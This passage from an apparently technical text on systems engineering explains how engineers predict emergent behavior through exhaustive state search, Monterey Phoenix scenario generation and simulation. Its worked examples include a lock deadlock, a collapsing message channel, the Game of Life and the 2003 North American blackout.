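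An exhaustive search, like a simulation, moves the parts forward one step at a time. But a simulation run follows a single course of events, so a hundred runs may miss a behavior that the next one would show. A completed search covers every course of events the model allows, so if the behavior does not turn up, the model cannot produce it. Searching a full description of a large system would take too much computation, so the model has to leave out nearly everything except the steps that matter to the question.

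### A deadlock in 25 states

The booking system that Kopetz and colleagues use to explain deadlock is small enough to search by hand. Let M be the lock on the payment record and S the lock on the seat. Process A takes M then S, and releases S then M. Process B takes S then M, and releases M then S. Only one process can hold each lock at a time, and a process that asks for a lock in use has to wait.

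Each process has five positions, one before its first step and one after each of its four steps, so the two processes have 5 × 5 = 25 joint states. The table lists them all.

| | B not started | B holds S | B holds S and M | B holds S, has released M | B finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A not started | start | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| A holds M | possible | permanent halt | ruled out | possible | possible |
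| A holds M and S | possible | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | possible |
| A holds M, has released S | possible | possible | ruled out | unreachable | possible |
| A finished | possible | possible | possible | possible | both finished |

The locks rule out five of the states, because in each of them both processes would hold the same lock. One other state breaks no rule but is unreachable, because the last step into it would have to be one process releasing a lock that the other already held. In 17 of the remaining 19 states, at least one process can take its next step, and in one both have finished. The other is the permanent halt, in which each process holds the lock that the other needs.

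The search finds the deadlock without anyone running the booking system, which makes the deadlock simple emergence. The search can also check a repair. If B takes M first, as A does, the locks rule out nine states, and the other sixteen all lead to the finish.

This result holds for any number of processes. If every process takes M before S and releases S before M, only the process that holds M can hold S. That process never has to wait for S, so it can always finish and release M for the next process. Checking this by search would require a separate search for each number of processes, so it makes sense to look for an argument first.

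This analysis predicts the behavior of the model, which may differ from that of the real system. Kopetz and colleagues assume that the hardware never fails, and the table is based on the assumption that the two processes can run at the same time. If the booking company ran every process of type A by day and every process of type B by night, the halt could not occur and the prediction would be a false alarm. It would be worse if an engineer wrongly assumed that the two types never overlap, because the search would then find no halt and the engineer would conclude that the system is safe.

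### How far the deadlock can be predicted

The table shows that the two processes can halt, and that they do so exactly when each takes its first lock before either takes its second. Kopetz and colleagues' claim that deadlock is "not predictable, even in theory" therefore holds at most for individual deadlocks in which two processes request the same lock at the same instant.

Some made-up timings show how narrow that case is. Suppose each process requests its second lock 10 milliseconds after its first. If B starts 9 milliseconds after A, it takes S just before A requests it, and the halt is certain. If B starts 11 milliseconds after A, A already has both locks and will finish, so there is no halt. The two request S at the same time only if the gap is exactly 10 milliseconds. The unstable hardware state that Kopetz and colleagues describe then determines which process gets S. If A gets it,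 both processes finish, and if B gets it, they halt.

At any other gap between the starting times, only a lack of data keeps an engineer from predicting an individual occurrence, since the starting times depend on when two customers press a button. Kopetz and colleagues also point out that each process is deterministic but the whole is not. In the table, this nondeterminism appears as states from which either process could move next, because the model omits the timing that determines which one does.

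How often the halt occurs depends on facts that are not in the table either. If a coin toss decides which process takes each step, the chance of a halt is one half. The halt occurs if the second step goes to the other process, but if the same process goes again, it holds both locks and the halt can no longer occur. With the made-up timings, if B starts at a random moment between 100 milliseconds before A and 100 milliseconds after, the chance is one in ten, because the halt requires a gap of under 10 milliseconds.

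Counting scenarios does not give the frequency of halting either. The steps can happen in six different orders, of which four finish and two halt. Under the coin toss, each halting order has a probability of ¼ and each finishing order ⅛, so the risk of halting is one in two, not the one in three that a simple count would suggest. An exhaustive search shows which outcomes are possible, but an engineer needs probabilities from another source to work out how often each one happens.

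### Generating every scenario with Monterey Phoenix

Filling in a table by hand is practical for two processes with five positions each. For larger designs, the US Naval Postgraduate School developed Monterey Phoenix, a language for modeling behavior whose tools generate the scenarios automatically. *Composition of Behavior Models for Systems Architecture* (Whitcomb, Auguston and Giammarco, 2015) explains the method, in the same volume as Maier's four grades.

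One of their examples is a withdrawal from a cash machine. The modeler describes the customer, the machine and the bank's database separately. The customer inserts a card and may ask for money, the machine reads the card and pays out or refuses, and the database checks identities and balances. The modeler then adds rules that connect the parts. For example, the customer has to insert the card before the machine can read it, and the machine has to dispense the money before the customer can take it.

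The program first lists everything each part could do on its own. It then tries every combination of one item from each list and keeps, as scenarios, those that satisfy all the connecting rules. Because some parts can repeat their steps forever, the modeler sets a limit on the number of repetitions, called the scope. The list of scenarios is complete up to that limit. People then read the scenarios to look for anything the system should not do.

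The customer has a separate model because he is part of the system's environment, which engineers easily take for granted. Whitcomb and colleagues show this with a login procedure. In a conventional diagram, the user always responds when the system prompts for identification, because the modeler drew an arrow from the prompt to the response. A separate model of the user can include the possibility that the user walks away, and the engineer then has to decide what the system should do in that case.

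The interaction rules remove most of the combinations. In *Practical Modeling Concepts for Engineering Emergence in Systems of Systems*, Giammarco (2018) reports that one model at scope 3 had 224 scenarios without the rules and 6 with them. Six scenarios are easy to read, but the other 218 also deserve some attention. Many are probably nonsense, such as a message that arrives before anyone has sent it. Others may be possible in the real system if nothing in it enforces the rules. Giammarco recommends relaxing control over the interactions before restricting it, so that designers see what each restriction has to prevent.

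*Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco, 2017) describes an unwanted behavior found in this way in an order processing system. Joanne Pilcher, a master's student, generated the system's scenarios and found that most orders ended normally, in delivery or cancellation. In one scenario, however, the order entered a waiting state after the customer had canceled it, and stayed there. The remedy was a new requirement that every transaction, once started, end as either delivered or canceled.

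Giammarco classifies the stuck order as simple emergence, but in her table she labels a hazard found by the same method as strong. In that hazard, a drone on a search mission has just enough fuel left to get home when it finds a new target and starts to track it. It may then crash. Giammarco takes her definitions from Page's scheme, where "strong" means unexpected. By Maier's definitions, both behaviors are simple because searching a small model revealed them in advance.

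The program does not identify which scenarios are bad. The drone model comes from *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (Revill, 2016), a thesis on search and rescue with groups of drones. Revill noticed scenarios in which a drone low on fuel flew home right after finding a possible target, as it was designed to do. He concluded that when the target may be a person lost at sea, the operator should be able to keep the drone there and sacrifice it. Giammarco lists this tracking as a hazard, but Revill considered it an option worth adding for the rescue mission.

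An automatic check cannot replace this kind of judgment, because somebody first has to state the property to be checked. The computer scientist John Rushby writes in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that one reason verified systems still fail is that the failure may involve a property nobody thought to require. Reading scenarios can reveal such omissions. Giammarco and Giles (2018) report in *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models Using Lightweight Formal Methods* that students from high school to graduate level found behaviors that met every known requirement but were not what the stakeholders intended.

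People can read only a limited number of scenarios carefully, though. Whitcomb and colleagues ran a model with nine parts at scope 3. In under five seconds, the program tried 35,100 combinations and kept 1,328 scenarios, which contained almost 80,000 events, about 60 per scenario. Nobody will read them all as carefully as a list of six. For lists this long, engineers have to rely on automatic checks, which will find only what somebody thought to look for.

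The evidence for Monterey Phoenix comes largely from its developers and their students. It shows that the method finds real design errors early, but the examples are all successes, so an engineer cannot learn from them how many unwanted behaviors went unnoticed in the same models.

### When the search is too small

A search can miss a behavior if the modeler sets the limit on repetitions too low. Whitcomb and colleagues' login system locks users out after three failed attempts, so the lockout appears when the search allows two retries but not when it allows only one. Similarly, the search cannot show a ten-message storage buffer overflowing unless it allows at least eleven messages.

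Users of Monterey Phoenix rely on the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors show up in small examples. The Naval Postgraduate School says that its users have found many serious errors with one, two or three repetitions. Revill describes a stronger test from Giammarco's doctoral dissertation, in which she used another search tool to check a model at scopes from 3 to 20. Every behavior she found at 20 was already present at 3. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and would not hold for the buffer.

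An engineer who knows that the buffer's size matters can shrink it in the model. A buffer with room for two messages overflows at the third, within scope 3, and the consequences will often be the same as for the larger buffer. But an engineer who doesn't know about the limit has no reason to shrink it, so a result of "no halt found" should always include the scope of the search. The school's overview, *Monterey Phoenix Behavior Modeling*, claims exhaustive checking without a scope limit only for models in which no event repeats. The table of 25 states is such a model, so its result is complete for one run of each process.

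Increasing the scope will not reveal an interaction that the modelers left out of the model. Revill mentions a 2010 military exercise in which a hawk attacked and disabled a small drone, and notes that his method might have shown this only if the modelers had included wildlife.

### When the search is too large

Adding parts multiplies the number of joint states. Two parts with ten states each have a hundred joint states, and ten such parts have ten billion. A computer that checks a million states a second would need almost three hours to check them all. For fifteen parts, it would need about 32 years. A machine ten times as fast could handle only one more part in the same time.

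The number of scenarios can grow even faster than the number of states. Two processes with four steps each can interleave their steps in 70 orders if no locks restrict them. Three such processes have 34,650 possible orders, and four have about 63 million, although those four have only 625 joint states. Monterey Phoenix avoids some of this growth by leaving events unordered unless a rule connects them, so one scenario can represent many orders. Whitcomb and colleagues still warn of an "exponential explosion" in the number of combinations and recommend discarding impossible ones as early as possible.

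Another suggested remedy is to exploit symmetry. If ten parts are identical, it often doesn't matter which of them is in which state, only how many are in each. For ten parts with ten states each, counting this way reduces ten billion joint states to 92,378. A group of identical drones may allow this reduction, but it is less useful for a system of systems whose parts come from different owners and behave differently.

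Engineers can also split the problem into parts and search each one separately. Revill found it extremely difficult to inspect the effects of all his drones' possible failures in a single model, and concluded that it was better to model each failure separately. But he noticed one inconsistency only when he put the failures into one model. A drone that crossed the boundary of its permitted area would delete its stored route before flying home, because the route might be faulty, while a drone that lost contact with its payload would fly home without deleting the route.

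Rushby describes the same danger in general terms. Engineers may verify that component A works with B and that A works with C, but the whole system can still fail because C disturbs the interaction between A and B. Smaller searches save time only by leaving out some combinations, so an engineer who splits a model needs a reason to believe that the pieces do not affect each other.

Rushby suggests exhaustively searching very abstract designs, which keep all the parts but describe each crudely. For the switching jam, an engineer could replace the lengths of the two queues with three states: the wait is longer on the highway, longer on the side road, or equal. A search of this model would show that the advice can swing back and forth, but not that the cycle takes half an hour, because that depends on how many cars are waiting, which the model leaves out.

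## Testing whether simulation predicts the behavior

Engineers use simulation when the answer depends on details that an exhaustive search has to leave out. To test for weak emergence, they model each part and run the models together many times from different starting conditions. The behavior is weakly emergent if it recurs reliably across these runs and the simplified models they had tried did not predict it.

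Engineers have to build the models from what they know about the parts. If they add a rule just to make the simulation match an observed behavior, seeing that behavior in the runs doesn't show that the simulation can predict it. They also need to define the behavior before the runs, for example as "more than 1,000 messages waiting after a minute", so that nobody can decide afterwards which runs count as showing it.

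The behavior recurs reliably if runs that start from similar conditions end in similar ways, so that someone who knows the conditions can predict what will happen, or at least how often the behavior will appear. It does not have to appear in every run.

### A message channel that collapses

Suppose a communication channel can carry 100 messages a second and its users send 90 new ones a second. While a message waits, its sender resends it every second, and the channel carries the copies as well as the originals. An engineer who compares the two rates will expect any backlog to shrink by ten messages a second until it clears.

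Every simulation run that starts with an empty channel will confirm this. Runs that start with up to nine waiting messages also clear, but in every run that starts with eleven or more, the backlog keeps growing. If the engineer first discovers the collapse in these runs, it is weak emergence, because simulation reproduces it every time and comparing the rates did not predict it.

A formula also describes the collapse. If Q messages are waiting, their senders add Q copies during the next second. In the same second, 90 new messages arrive and the channel carries 100, so the new backlog is Q(next) = 2Q − 10, or zero if that is negative. A backlog of 8 falls to 6, then to 2, and then clears. A backlog of 12 grows to 14, 18, 26 and 42, and passes 1,000 after nine seconds. At exactly 10, the copies use up all the spare capacity and the backlog stays the same.

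Engineers can calculate the backlog directly, without working through each second in turn. Until it clears, its size after n seconds is 10 + (Q − 10) × 2ⁿ, where Q is the starting backlog. Once engineers know this formula, the collapse is simple emergence, although the channel has not changed.

The same reasoning works for designs that nobody has simulated. If only a tenth of the waiting messages are resent each second, a backlog of 100 uses up the spare capacity, so the channel can recover from any smaller backlog.

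### Simulating individuals or totals

The formula for the channel tracks a single total. System-dynamics simulation tracks several totals, called stocks, and the flows that raise or lower them. Agent-based simulation represents each part separately, with its own state and rules, and adds up what the parts do to get the totals. An agent-based model of the channel would give each sender a list of unanswered messages and a rule for when to resend them.

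System dynamics is suitable when the parts are similar and only their number matters. It needs little data and runs quickly, so engineers can try many designs. Agent-based simulation takes more data and computing time, but engineers need it when the parts follow different rules or when it matters which parts interact.

A model that tracks only totals can miss a collapse in one part of the system. Suppose two channels like the one above have 2 and 14 messages waiting, and senders cannot switch between them. A model that combines the channels has a backlog of 16 and spare capacity of 20 messages a second. It predicts that the backlog will fall to 12, then to 4, and then clear. A model that keeps the channels separate correctly predicts that the first will clear at once, while the second's backlog will grow to 18, 26 and 42 in the same three seconds.

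In *Agent-Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of A System-of-Systems*, Hsu, Garcia and colleagues (2009) chose agent-based models for military operations that depend on a shared communication network. They point out that SysML, a language systems engineers use to describe designs, was not made to capture emergent behavior. A diagram can show which parts exchange messages without showing what happens when they all send at once.

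### Outcomes that only a run reveals

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau argues that some outcomes have no formula like the one for the channel, so the only way to find them is to run the system. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, where a living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

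The future of some patterns is obvious from the rule. In a two-by-two block of living cells, each cell has three living neighbors and survives. No dead cell next to the block has more than two living neighbors, so none comes alive and the block never changes. A row of three living cells, called a blinker, alternates between horizontal and vertical forever.

The R pentomino, five cells arranged roughly like the letter R, is much harder to predict. It spreads in a disorderly way and throws off gliders, and nobody can tell from looking at it whether it will grow forever. Bedau says the only way to find out is to watch. After 1,103 steps, the pattern settles into blocks, blinkers and similar small patterns within an area of 51 by 109 cells, apart from a few gliders that move away.

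Bedau contrasts this with a game he calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes to life if any neighbor is alive and living cells never die. A single living cell grows into a square 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps, so we can calculate without running the game that there will be 2,001 × 2,001 = 4,004,001 living cells after 1,000 steps.

His argument holds however fast the computer is. He imagines a calculator vastly faster than any human, which might give the fate of the R pentomino in an instant but would still have to work through the steps. The argument also does not depend on what people have discovered, so he would not call the channel's collapse weakly emergent even while the engineer knew it only from simulation.

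Bedau does not prove that the R pentomino has no shortcut, but there is a stronger argument about patterns in general. John Conway, who invented the game, proved that its patterns can be arranged into a computer that can run any program. A method that could tell for every pattern whether it grows forever could therefore also tell for every program whether it ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program. This rules out a shortcut that works for all patterns, but a particular pattern may still have one.

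Bedau's definition also needs a clear boundary between simulating a system and reasoning about it, but his own example mixes the two. The grid is infinite, so the program has to skip the empty regions, on the grounds that nothing can happen there. The run alone also cannot show that the growth has ended for good, because there are always more steps to come. To know that, one has to use the rule to show that blocks stay as they are, blinkers repeat and escaping gliders never meet anything. The result arguably still needs simulation, because nobody would have known which patterns to reason about without first running the 1,103 steps, but simulation alone cannot establish it.

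Modelers of real systems also choose how much detail to include. A traffic simulation can update each car every second or every tenth of a second, and it can treat a driver as one unit or model the driver's eyes and feet separately. Only a perfect copy of the traffic would leave nothing out. If any choice of units is allowed, even applying 2Q − 10 repeatedly could count as a simulation, with the backlog as its only part. The formula with 2ⁿ skips the intermediate seconds, so it is a shortcut whichever units are chosen.

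Another problem is that people can reuse a simulation's result without running the simulation again. Someone who has read that the R pentomino stops growing can predict that the next one will stop too. Bedau can answer that this knowledge still comes from a simulation, but that doesn't make the prediction worse. An engineer who finds a hazard in a published collection of simulated cases can foresee it as well as the person who ran the simulations.

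Bedau also describes a slightly weaker kind of emergence, in which a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice. This is closer to what engineers need than his main definition. Maier's weak grade avoids most of the difficulty because it depends only on the models people have tried.

Whether someone needs a simulation also depends on what they want to predict. In a variant of the Game of Life that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbors are alive now. Almost every starting pattern spreads into a random, constantly changing mixture of living and dead cells. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict this, but finding out which cells will be alive at step 500 requires another run.

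### An average that the rules did not predict

Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, tested whether averages are easier to predict than exact patterns by asking what share of the cells in the Game of Life would be alive in the long run. He randomly filled a 201-by-201 grid, with opposite edges joined, to each whole-number percentage of live cells from 0 to 100. He did 30 runs of 5,000 steps at each density, for a total of 3,030 runs.

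From most starting densities between about 7 and 70 percent, the living cells ended up covering around 2.9 percent of the grid. Populations that started below about 3 percent tended to die out, and so did almost all that started above 80 percent.

Schmickl then tried to derive these figures from the rule alone. Three living neighbors lead to births and four or more lead to deaths, so the density should settle where cells have about 3.5 living neighbors out of eight, or 43.75 percent. Cells keep their present state with two living neighbors and die with fewer, so a population should die out at densities below two in eight, or 25 percent. The predicted settling density is about 15 times the observed figure, and the predicted threshold for dying out is about 8 times the observed one. The reasoning also did not explain the collapse at high densities.

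A more careful average does only a little better. If every cell is alive with probability p, independently of the others, the expected density at the next step is

28p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p³(1 − p)⁵.

The first term covers living cells with two living neighbors, and the second covers all cells with three. This expression equals p at about 19 percent, below which the population would die out, and at about 37 percent, where it would settle. It does explain the other collapse, because overcrowding at the first step leaves too few survivors. But it predicts that collapse at about 56 percent, well below the observed 80 percent.

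Both calculations treat the living cells as randomly mixed, which is true only at the start. The cells soon form small patterns with empty space between them, and Schmickl says this is why the prediction fails. The model that added two channels together failed for a similar reason, because it left out where the messages were waiting.

Schmickl next outlined a system-dynamics model with three stocks: empty areas, areas frozen into fixed or repeating patterns, and areas that are still active. The model needs ten numbers, but he could derive only three of them from the rule and saw no way to derive the others, such as the rate at which gliders reactivate frozen areas.

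A formula from ecology worked much better. It describes a population of N that dies out below a threshold A and otherwise approaches a level C, with a change at each step of

R(N/A − 1)(1 − N/C)N.

Schmickl set C to 1,172 living cells, which is 2.9 percent of the grid, and A to 1,000, because his runs had shown similar values. He then adjusted R, which sets the speed of change, until the formula matched the runs as closely as possible. The formula reproduced the final density and both collapses because its figures came from the simulation.

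Schmickl also applied his first method, reasoning from the number of living neighbors, to three variants of the game, including Bedau's 2-2 Life.

| Rule | Predicted density | Density in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 43.75% | about 2.9% |
| Births also with four living neighbors | 56.25% | 50.7% |
| 2-2 Life | 31.25% | 27.1% |
| Births with four, survival with one to four | 56.25% | 48.0% |

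The method's results on the three variants gave good reason to trust it, but its prediction for the Game of Life was off by a factor of 15. Schmickl does not know what in the rule makes the difference. A simplified model that works for several similar systems may still fail for the next one, so engineers should check it against at least a few simulation runs of the new system.

Simulation reliably leads from the rule to the long-run density. For starting densities of 10, 15 and 20 percent, the median final densities were 2.8, 2.9 and 2.9 percent. Closer to the threshold, the results varied more, and runs that started at 5 percent ended anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6 percent. By Maier's definition, the density of 2.9 percent is weakly emergent. Schmickl suggests that it may be strongly emergent, by which he means that no consistent model leads from the rule to the result. He would treat every emergent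 property as strong until somebody finds such a model. Two simplified models failed, but this does not show that no model could succeed.

The fitted formula can predict the outcome for new starting densities but not for a new rule, which would need new runs to supply the formula's figures. The channel's formula comes from the design, so it still works when the designers change how often senders repeat a message. If engineers call a behavior simple because a fitted formula predicts it, they should record which design the figures came from.

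### What clean runs prove

When a bad event never occurs in a set of simulation runs, engineers can still put an upper limit on how common it might be. If its probability in each run is p, the chance that it occurs in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n runs without the event give a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 3/n.

The bound for 1,000 clean runs is 0.3 percent. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the results are compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 events in a million uses. To lower the bound to one event in a million uses, engineers would need about three million clean runs, which would take a single computer almost six years at one minute per run.

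The runs also have to be independent. A thousand runs of the channel with steady arrivals and no initial backlog are identical, so they provide no more evidence than one. For the bound to apply to real use, the starting conditions must occur as often in the simulation as they do in reality. Each run also has to last long enough for the event to happen. A run of the R pentomino that stops after 1,000 steps, for example, ends before the pattern settles.

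Random sampling is a slow way to find a rare hazard. Suppose the real channel starts with more than ten waiting messages in one of every 500 uses. If an engineer simulates a thousand runs with realistic starting conditions, there is about a 13 percent chance that none of them will show the collapse. An engineer who deliberately starts with a large backlog will find it in the first run.

Engineers can look for such conditions by trying widely spaced settings, repeating the runs at each one, and then testing more closely wherever the results change abruptly. For the channel, this would lead them to the difference between nine and eleven waiting messages. Runs chosen this way show the conditions for a collapse, but engineers have to combine them with operating data to estimate how often it happens. If every run that starts with more than ten waiting messages collapses, and the operator's records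 show such a start in one use out of 500, they should expect about 2,000 collapses in a million uses.

As with an exhaustive search, even three million clean runs would say nothing about a collapse that results from something the modelers left out.

### Detecting the behavior in the results

An emergent behavior may go unnoticed in a simulation run, especially if the simulation records only how each part performs. *Identifying and quantifying emergent behavior through system of systems modeling and simulation* (Cummings, 2015) addressed this problem for weapons that the US Department of Defense builds as systems of systems. Cost and the environment may make it impossible to test every configuration in the field, and simulations of the individual components cannot show behavior that comes from their interactions.

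Cummings designed a simulation framework with a collector that gathers measurements of the system of systems as a whole. Analysts can exchange components and change their settings without extensive reprogramming. The dissertation also describes a process for identifying and measuring emergent behavior in the results.

For example, two air defense batteries might each hit every aircraft they fire at, but keep choosing the same targets and let other aircraft through. Each battery's records would show only successes. The fault would appear in a count of the aircraft that neither fired at, which measures the two batteries together. Exchangeable components would also help, because four kinds of radar, three command systems and five launchers already give 60 combinations to try.

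Such a collector can measure only what someone has chosen to record. In *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, Szabo and Teo (2015) tried to find emergent behavior without choosing beforehand what to look for. Their method runs each part of a system alone, overlays the results in every possible combination, and compares the resulting states with those the system passes through when its parts interact. States that occur only with interaction are candidates for emergent behavior.

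The method was tested on simulated ducks and geese flying over a grid. Each bird avoids collisions, matches the speed and direction of nearby birds of its own kind, and stays close to them. The simulation stops when a state repeats, because the states that follow would repeat too. With ten birds on an eight-by-eight grid, the interacting flock passed through 26 states, 23 of which could not come from birds flying alone.

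To find those 23, the program had to generate 13,314,066 combinations of solo flights, which took about an hour. With four birds it had needed only 767. Almost all of this work went into combinations the flock never came near.

Szabo and Teo therefore developed a faster version that skips the combinations. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far interaction has moved the birds from where they would have been alone, and counts a state as emergent if the result is above a chosen threshold. With this version, they could simulate 1,024 birds on a 128 by 128 grid in about nine hours.

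The faster version did not narrow the search much. At a threshold of 0.1, it marked 4,060 of the 4,072 states as emergent. Szabo and Teo acknowledge that this threshold is low and that a higher one might miss interesting behavior. The method can show that interaction produced a state, but an expert still has to say which of the marked states matter, either by recognizing the behavior or by describing it to the program. For the ten birds, Szabo and Teo defined a flock as at least five birds of one kind flying together, each next to another of its kind.

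The faster version also considers only direct interactions between the parts. But the drivers in the switching jam affect one another indirectly, through the queues and the navigation company's advice, and the senders on the overloaded channel affect one another through its backlog. Szabo and Teo's measure would need to include these effects before engineers could rely on it to find either failure.

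## When simulations disagree with one another or with events

Sometimes a behavior appears in some runs of a simulation but not in others, and nobody can predict which runs will show it. Such behavior may be strongly emergent in Maier's sense.

To test for strong emergence, engineers first check each step of the behavior against the known properties of the parts. If no step contradicts them, they repeat the runs and look for a condition that separates runs with the behavior from those without it. For the switching jam, the condition was that more than 25 percent of drivers obeyed the navigation company. Finding it changed the jam's grade from strong to weak emergence.

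If nobody finds such a condition, the engineers can still check whether the behavior appears about equally often in every batch of runs. Suppose a jam appears in 24 percent of one batch of 1,000 runs and in 26 percent of another. Chance alone often produces a difference that large, so the simulation gives a steady estimate of how often the jam occurs. If the randomness in the model matches the randomness on the road, the jam is weak emergence when the goal is to predict how often it occurs, and strong emergence when the goal is to predict a particular jam. But if three teams make equally reasonable assumptions about the same roads and get 2, 25 and 60 percent, the jam is strong emergence for both goals.

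### Why runs disagree

In some systems, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they determine the outcome. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. After eight steps, a starting value of 0.300 leads to 0.800, while 0.301 leads to 0.056. The gap between two nearby numbers doubles at each step, so an error of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole range after about twenty steps. Measuring the starting number a thousand times as precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

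Two teams that round their data differently will therefore get different answers, although neither has made a mistake. But over many random starts, the number ends above one half about half the time, so the frequency of that outcome is predictable.

Runs can also disagree because the modelers lack data that another owner has. The navigation company may know what share of drivers follow its advice, but the highway department has to guess. When its modelers drew the share at random between 10 and 30 percent, the jam appeared in a quarter of the runs. If they had drawn it between 10 and 40 percent, the jam would have appeared in half the runs, with the same roads and drivers. The frequency of jams across runs therefore reflected the range the modelers guessed rather than the traffic. The real share is a single number at any given time, so the jam either occurs or it doesn't. The modelers can't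 find out which by running more simulations, but they might by asking the company for the share.

The third cause is that participants change their behavior when they learn of an outcome or a forecast. Suppose 1,100 drivers plan to cross a bridge that can carry 1,000 cars an hour, and 200 of them will stay home if the radio forecasts a jam. Either forecast will be wrong, because only 900 cars will come if the radio forecasts a jam, and all 1,100 will come if it forecasts free traffic. Modelers who know about the 200 drivers could announce an even chance of a jam, hoping that half of the 200 stay home. But after a few false alarms, perhaps only 50 will respond, and a model based on how drivers behaved last month will fail again.

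### The blackout of August 14, 2003

Adcock and colleagues class the North American blackout of 2003 as strong emergence in Page's sense. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives enough detail to also apply Maier's test.

The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. American Electric Power (AEP) ran neighboring lines, and two coordinating organizations, MISO and PJM, monitored wider regions.

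| Time on August 14 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | FirstEnergy loses a 597-megawatt generator, Eastlake 5 |
| 14:14 to 15:59 | FirstEnergy's control-room computers fail |
| 15:05 to 15:57 | Three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines shut down, beginning with Harding-Chamberlin |
| 15:39 to 16:08 | The 138-kilovolt network in northern Ohio collapses |
| 16:05:57 | Another 345-kilovolt line, Sammis-Star, shuts down |
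| 16:10:36 | Lines and generators in Michigan start to shut down |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:10:46 to 16:12 | The Northeast and parts of Canada break up into electrical islands |

When a line shuts down, the power it carried shifts to other lines, which may then overload. Suppose three lines can carry 100 megawatts each and share a flow of 180, or 60 each. If one shuts down, the other two carry 90 each, which is within their limits. If a second shuts down before anyone acts, the last line receives all 180 megawatts and shuts down too. The operators therefore have to cut the flow to 100 megawatts after the first loss, so that one line could carry it alone. The industry's rules gave them 30 minutes to do this.

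At 15:05, just before the Harding-Chamberlin line shut down, the real grid could still withstand any single loss that the investigators simulated. Their model of the eastern grid included more than 57,600 lines and was matched to readings at over 1,500 locations. None of the more than 800 losses they simulated overloaded a line or pushed a voltage outside its limits. With Harding-Chamberlin gone, two of those losses would have immediately overloaded several lines.

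FirstEnergy's operators did not prepare the grid for the next loss because they did not know they needed to. Their main alarm and monitoring system had failed, and they had no backup and no procedure for checking that their tools still worked. The company's computer staff and operators also had no effective way to keep each other informed. MISO, which was responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's area, was using data that were not live and did not detect that one more loss could overload the grid. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, so MISO also lacked the formal authority it needed, although the Task Force says MISO should have issued orders anyway.

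Meanwhile, trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too close to its wires put three 345-kilovolt lines and one 138-kilovolt line out of service. If each of three lines has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, assuming that the failures are independent gives a predicted chance of one in a billion of losing all three. That prediction is far too low if the same neglected trees threaten all of them.

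### Did equipment fail?

Adcock and colleagues write that the shutdown was systemic and involved no equipment failure, which is not literally true. The Task Force lists deficient equipment among the causes of the Ohio phase, along with deficient practices and human decisions, and FirstEnergy's computers began failing 51 minutes before the first of the three lines shut down. Whether the lines failed is less clear, because shutting down after touching a tree arguably protects a line as its designers intended.

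The claim is partly true, though. According to the Task Force, none of the electrical conditions before 15:05, including unavailable generators and low voltages, directly caused the blackout. Under the industry's standards, operators are also expected to keep the grid running when parts of it fail at unpredictable times. A few failures became a blackout because they coincided with untrimmed trees, out-of-date data and operators who did not know the state of their own grid. The blackout can therefore be emergent even though equipment failed.

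### Two companies' forecasts for the same grid

AEP had predicted a similar collapse. In the summer of 2002, one of its transformers, which connected to a FirstEnergy line, was severely overloaded on eleven days. AEP modeled what would happen if the transformer failed and then studied more extreme disturbances. It found nine pairs of outages that would probably have led to a cascade and a voltage collapse across northeast Ohio when power flows to the north were heavy. AEP presented these results to FirstEnergy on May 21, 2003, less than three months before the blackout. According to the meeting notes, neither company could find a change to the lines or operating procedures that would control the flow through the transformer that summer.

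FirstEnergy's forecasts were more reassuring. For a regional study published in 2000 that projected conditions in 2003, the company reported no evidence of a risk of cascading outages. Its study for the summer of 2003 mainly considered the loss of one component at a time. It assumed that every line would be in service and that only one power plant, Davis-Besse, would be out. On August 14, two more generating units were out as scheduled, and Eastlake 5 also went out.

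Despite this disagreement, a voltage collapse in northeast Ohio was weakly rather than strongly emergent in Maier's sense by May 2003 at the latest. AEP had simulated pairs of losses under heavy load, while FirstEnergy had concentrated on one loss at a time in an otherwise healthy grid. An engineer with both studies could have seen which one covered the dangerous conditions. AEP's results are less informative about the rest of the blackout, since they concerned northeast Ohio and did not show how far a collapse would spread.

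The possibility of a cascade and some of its conditions were therefore predictable, but the exact sequence was not. There are about 85 million ways to choose three losses from a list of 800, and the model would have to include trees and alarm software to show which of those combinations deserved attention. The frequency of large blackouts was partly predictable. Records of earlier outages could support an estimate of how often they happen somewhere in North America, but not of the risk around Cleveland that summer, which depended on FirstEnergy's maintenance.

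The particular event became easier to predict during the afternoon. In the morning, nobody could have known that the three lines would fail. After 15:05, a simulation with live data could have shown that the grid was one loss away from overloads, an hour before Sammis-Star shut down. In the investigators' model, if the Perry nuclear plant had shut down before 15:05, another 150 megawatts of demand, about 2 percent of the Cleveland-Akron load, might have been enough to cause a voltage collapse. When a grid is this close to a threshold, a forecaster cannot say whether it will hold but can say that it is in danger, which is reason enough to reduce the load.

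### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

According to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), US stock indices were already down more than 4 percent on May 6, 2010, when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. The summary adds that many of the almost 8,000 securities traded that day had similar swings.

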